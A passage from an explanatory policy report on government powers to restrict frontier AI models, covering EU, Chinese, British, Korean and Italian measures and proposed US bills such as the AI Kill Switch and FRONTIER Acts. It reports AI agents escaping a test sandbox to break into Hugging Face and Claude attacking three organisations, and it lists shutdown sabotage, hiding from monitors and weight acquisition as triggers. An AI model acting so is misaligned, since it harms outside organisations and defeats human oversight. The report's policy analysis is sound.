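The most serious inquiries concern the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor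 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the European Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test.

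The Commission has two reasonable answers. First, the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and this duty would mean little if all development were exempt. Second, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on general release at the time. The exemption gives OpenAI a better defence for the unreleased research model.

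Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A small team can send questionnaires to 30 companies, but testing even one model as thoroughly as Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra takes far more work. The office can hire independent experts and has a 60-member scientific panel to advise it.

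Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November, urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months isn't long for a European investigation, and a rushed case could fail in court. But models have short commercial lives. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, while Anthropic marked Mythos Preview as deprecated about two months after announcing it. An ordinary investigation may end after customers have moved to a newer model, so it is more useful for changing how a company works than for stopping a particular model.

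### China's registration system

China has required some AI services to register since August 15, 2023, when rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies took effect. The requirement covers services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A company doesn't have to register a model that it uses only for research or offers only abroad.

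A company that has trained its own model, or further trained someone else's, applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national regulator. The company submits a security assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also question the model themselves. A company that builds an app on an already registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

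A technical standard published in 2024, which later became a national standard, lists 31 risks. Under the 2024 version, a company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

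The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining state power or national unity. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard mainly tests what a model will say, so a model could pass without anyone measuring whether it can find and exploit software flaws on its own, the ability that alarmed American officials.

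By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full registration, 238 of them that year. The total had roughly doubled by November 2025. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not of those that fail, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

In practice, this process works as a licence requirement, because companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch, although the Chinese term for it means "filing". The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until August 31, when the regulator accepted the first group of services. Such a wait gives the regulator the kind of leverage Loesel warned about when he opposed a similar system in the United States.

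The regulator can order a service to correct a problem, and can suspend it if the company refuses or the violation is serious. In 2024, officials in the city of Chongqing made an AI writing website stop generating text for 15 days because it could still produce banned content. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products, including some that hadn't registered. Companies can ask for an administrative review or sue, but they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product.

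### Britain and South Korea

Britain's AISI can't require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It depends on cooperation, as CAISI does in the United States, and developers have given it early access to some of their strongest models. The British government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but testing is still voluntary. AISI puts pressure on developers mainly through publicity. For example, customers could take its findings about GPT-6 Astra into account.

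South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report on this work to the science ministry. They don't need approval before releasing a model. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

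The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is trivial for a large developer, so the orders rely heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. South Korea's privacy law is a stronger tool, which its regulator used against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

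Italy used data-protection law to take ChatGPT offline before the AI Act existed. On March 30, 2023, its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models, didn't tell people enough about the collection and didn't check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

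ChatGPT can't answer people without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. This was fairly easy because the order, unlike the one on Fable 5, depended on people's location, not their nationality.

The Garante then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the block. The order had applied only to OpenAI's service, so Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

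DeepSeek responded very differently. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. Two days later the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could often keep using it, and the website remained reachable.

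DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator. It agreed to suspend new downloads there from February 15, and its app returned to stores on April 28 after the company changed its privacy practices. Anyone in either country could also run DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model on their own computers without sending data to China. That would have avoided much of the privacy problem, but not any danger in the model itself.

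The Garante would find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today. Under the EU's "one-stop shop" for privacy cases, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no European office in early 2023 but has since opened one in Ireland. The Garante could still act alone in an urgent case, usually for no more than three months.

### The regimes compared

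| Regime | Degree of compulsion | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification before release; afterwards, requests backed by large fines | Yes, for developers' duties; no fixed test for a withdrawal | EU courts |
| China's registration | A licence requirement in practice; suspension orders | Yes, mostly about a model's answers | Administrative review, then Chinese courts |
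| British testing | None | No pass mark | No binding decision to appeal |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Orders backed by small fines | Yes, for developers' duties | Administrative appeal, then Korean courts |
| Italy's privacy orders | Orders backed by large fines | Yes, for handling personal data | Italian courts |

China has the clearest pass mark, but its tests measure political and social content better than dangerous abilities. The EU's rules cover cyberattacks and loss of control directly, and officials judge case by case when a risk justifies taking a model off the market. That flexibility is hard to avoid because a clean test result proves little, but it means a European developer can't tell from the rules what would trigger a withdrawal. The developer would at least receive reasons and could challenge the decision in court.

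### When the developer and its servers are abroad

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their citizens use models that American or Chinese companies run, often on servers in other countries, so a government has to find someone it can enforce orders against.

The EU makes foreign developers appoint a representative in Europe before they sell a general-purpose model there, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. South Korea has a similar rule for larger companies. These rules give officials someone to send requests to, but they work only if the company wants to keep its customers in that market, as DeepSeek's reply to Italy shows.

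A government can also act through local companies that deliver the service, by telling cloud companies to stop running a model in domestic data centres, app stores to remove an app, or internet providers to block a website. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot on X, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised better safeguards. The Commission opened an investigation of X over the same problem under the Digital Services Act, Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

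Such blocks stop casual users, but many can be bypassed with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. China enforces its blocks more strictly. Under its AI rules, the CAC must have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, and the country already runs an extensive system for filtering the internet.

A government that can't stop the public from using a model can still restrict its own staff. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans protect official information without the developer's help.

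Examining a foreign model is harder than blocking one. Stan reported that the Commission spent months seeking access to Mythos, and Anthropic eventually offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can now demand access to models on the European market, but a developer can still refuse access to its strongest model if it keeps that model off the market there. Foreign governments also cannot make an American company keep supplying a model that Washington has told it to cut off, as allies learned in June.

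Blocking a model also protects a country from some harms much better than others. When OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023, it stopped collecting their conversations, which dealt with part of the Garante's complaint. Blocking a model because of its hacking skills gives a country much less protection, because criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack that country's hospitals. The hospitals' security staff also lose a tool for finding security flaws before criminals do.

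## What laws have been proposed to govern these powers?

Since June 2026, members of Congress have proposed at least eight bills or drafts on frontier models. Some would only make developers report dangerous incidents, while others would let officials shut a model down, block its release or stop its training. None had become law by early December, so officials still had to rely on requests and on older statutes such as the export control act.

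### The choices a statute has to make

A law that lets officials restrict models must define which models it covers. It can set a threshold for the computing used in training, the cost of that computing, the developer's revenue or the model's abilities. Computing, cost and revenue are easy to check. A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A test of abilities measures the danger most directly, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the law applies.

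Congress also has to choose which agency decides. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), knows critical infrastructure well. The Commerce Department has CAISI's testers, but it must also promote American business.

The standard of proof probably matters most. Officials who must show that a model has already caused harm will seldom shut down a safe one, but they may act too late to prevent a disaster. Requiring them to show only a risk lets them act in time, but a mistaken or hostile official could then shut down almost any model. A time limit and a quick appeal reduce the harm from such mistakes.

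### Bills on reporting

The House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers. A developer would then have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that something on the bill's list had happened. The list is much broader than those in the state laws because it doesn't require that anyone was hurt. It includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and the ability to help with serious cyberattacks or weapons. Near misses count if only luck prevented the harm. Penalties can reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

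Under this bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face if Commerce had designated the research model. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not trying to make its agents leave their sandbox.

The bill gives Commerce no power to shut a model down. It also bars governments from using a company's report to regulate or penalise that company, though they can use it to deal with a danger. This restriction could protect careless developers. Supporters can reply that companies will be more open if their reports can't be used against them, and that prosecutors can still use evidence they find independently. It isn't clear whether an agency could use such a report to justify a shutdown order under another law, since the order would both regulate the company and deal with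 a danger.

A much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, appeared on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its lead authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later criticised the handling of GPT-5.6. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed outside auditors. Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, and fines could reach $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years.

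The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. The summary lists no power to shut down a model. The Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order eight days after the draft appeared, and the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July had a long section on emergency orders.

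### The AI Kill Switch Act

The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require developers to be able to cut off users or shut a model down, and would let DHS order them to do so. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A developer that only publishes weights may therefore fall outside it.

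DHS could issue an order only after deciding that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with an instruction to shut down
- a model hid its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage
- a model pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights

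The order has to be proportionate, but the bill sets no end date for it. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, though it must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. Disobeying an order can cost $20 million a day, so a company that ignored one for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, could owe $380 million.

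The sponsors, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the bill might not have covered the break-in, because OpenAI's agents were in a structured test. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the testing exemption to events that stay inside the test environment.

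TechRepublic also raised the problem of businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider whether milder measures would be enough, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Critics also fear that attackers could misuse a shutdown mechanism. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a supporter of the bill answered that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system.

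### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day, July 23. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend the law to dangerous models if better algorithms made it possible to train them with less computing.

The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain autonomous crimes or attacks, or a model escaping control. Unlike an order under export law, a restriction under this power could have stopped OpenAI's July test.

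The process has two steps. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. Commerce must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless it explains in writing why the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing, where Commerce must share its evidence and show that the evidence is adequate. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

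An order would also apply to later models distilled from the restricted one, meaning those trained largely on its answers. It would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate the order, so a cloud company couldn't keep the model running.

The bill's weak point is its limit on court review. A company generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until Commerce issues a final one, unless it claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that accused officials of punishing it for its opinions, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case, might have to wait. If Commerce let the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine it. Judges may be poorly placed to assess an emergency within days, but Commerce would run the hearing, so the company would have no independent judge at the stage when a shutdown does the most damage.

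Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use an unrelated statute for that purpose, but they could still give a different reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and the government could argue that this falls outside the clause.

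The July bill would also have overridden state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, including much of California's and New York's laws. In return, developers would have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the largest would have had to hire licensed outside assessors. Developers would have chosen and paid these assessors, which could have made the assessors lenient. To prevent this, the bill included rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence, but it would also have protected assessors from nearly all lawsuits.

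### Proposals from think tanks

The Atlantic Council's proposal would limit the government's power more tightly. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, and Congress would then put them into law. CAISI would do the testing, and the export control bureau, BIS, could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending public access, officials would have to find "broad, ongoing harm". The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

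This division of work would have forced officials to say in June exactly what CAISI had tested. But it depends on an agency that the Atlantic Council itself describes as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Companies may also stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to an order against them, so the proposal recommends that the thresholds for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

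The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These limits would apply whichever law officials used, closing the gap in the FRONTIER Act's clause. But an override could be slow, and Congress can already reverse an order by passing a law if it has the votes.

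| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DHS, through CISA | Commerce Secretary | BIS, on a CAISI finding |
| What officials must show | A listed incident has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Notice to the developer | None required | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | A period set in published criteria |
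| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | 30 days, renewable with new evidence |
| Review | DHS within five days; D.C. Circuit | Commerce hearing within 30 days; courts after a final order | An appeal, with details left open |
| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | Three days | 48 hours |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | None proposed |

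### A jailbreak three days after launch

Suppose a company releases a hosted model that all three designs cover. Three days later, a security firm shows officials that a simple prompt makes the model write working attacks on software that hundreds of hospitals use. Nobody seems to have misused the prompt yet, and the developer expects the safeguards to take ten days to fix.

DHS probably couldn't act under the Kill Switch Act, because the model has caused no damage and the only known case is the security firm's test. DHS could act if criminals later used the prompt and did $100 million of damage, but the hospitals would already have suffered the attack. The bill doesn't limit officials' other powers, so they would still have export controls, and the government might do much the same as it did in June.

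Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on day 4 if the attacks could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. The order could cover only the model's help with hacking, leaving other customers unaffected. The developer might argue, as Anthropic did, that other models offer the same help. The bill supports that argument by covering only weapons assistance that isn't publicly available. But it also excludes information available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a rival chatbot doesn't count.

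If the developer finished its repair on day 14, it could apply to have the order lifted, and Commerce would have to answer by day 28. A ten-day repair could therefore lead to a 24-day restriction. A developer that disputed the danger could ask for a hearing on day 4 and get a decision by day 34. Both deadlines allow more time than the Fable 5 shutdown lasted, although officials could move faster.

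Under the Atlantic Council's plan, CAISI could confirm the jailbreak quickly, but a strict reading of "ongoing harm" would stop BIS from acting until someone used it. If attacks on hospitals began on day 10 and BIS acted that day, Congress would have the finding by day 12 and the order would expire on day 40.

The FRONTIER Act handles this case best because it lets officials act before anyone is hurt and requires their order to end. The Act would be even better if a judge could review a provisional order within a few days. The Atlantic Council's plan would need only a small change to cover imminent harm as well as harm already under way.

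### Permission before release

Emergency orders deal with models that have already caused alarm, while other proposals would let the government stop a release in advance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting in September. The bill would let the government block models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

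The draft would also give developers a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic harm. Under one version, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). "Reasonable" is vague, so a cautious company might not know when it had done enough. But courts have long applied similar standards in negligence cases, and a flexible rule won't go out of date as quickly as a list of required tests. The senators disagreed about who should do the testing, with Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts.

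Two stronger bills followed in the week of December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Hashim and colleagues say it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least replace an unwritten requirement with one that Congress had debated. A licensing law needs a deadline for decisions. The Act would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

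The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would cover the stage at which the July attack happened. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, such as Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. A new regulator would need time to hire people who can test these models, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out less than three months apart, so several generations of models could appear before the main rules applied.

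### Stopping or slowing training

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would intervene even earlier, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have cabinet rank. If it reviewed models before training, developers would need its approval to train them.

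*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it covers very broadly. They include any that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might find that models already on sale meet that test. Supporters can answer that a narrow definition would apply only once a system was too capable to control. It is harder to answer the objection that an American ban wouldn't bind developers in China, who could catch up during the pause. The bill would therefore work much better alongside an international agreement.

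Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to block risky training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to find faults in the model before it could pass them on to its successor. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

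Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. Anthropic has an interest in rules that its competitors would find harder to follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that the danger is real, or that the largest companies would all benefit.

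Whether a law protects the leading developers from competition depends on its details. The July FRONTIER Act applied its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so nearly all start-ups would avoid them. A waiting period would also set back the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models to use in research. Sacks's objection is stronger against a licence that every new competitor would need, and it also applies to the administration's current secret framework.

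### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4; its frontier rules led to the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, June 25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to House committees, July 23; Trahan has since published a revised version |
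| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 3 |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in late September, with no published text |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, early December |

The Senate talks had looked like the best chance of a law in 2026, but they had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, Roll Call reported that month in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

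The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority makes hearings and committee votes more likely, but Republican support still matters because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

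The administration is meanwhile adding its own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would have required by law.
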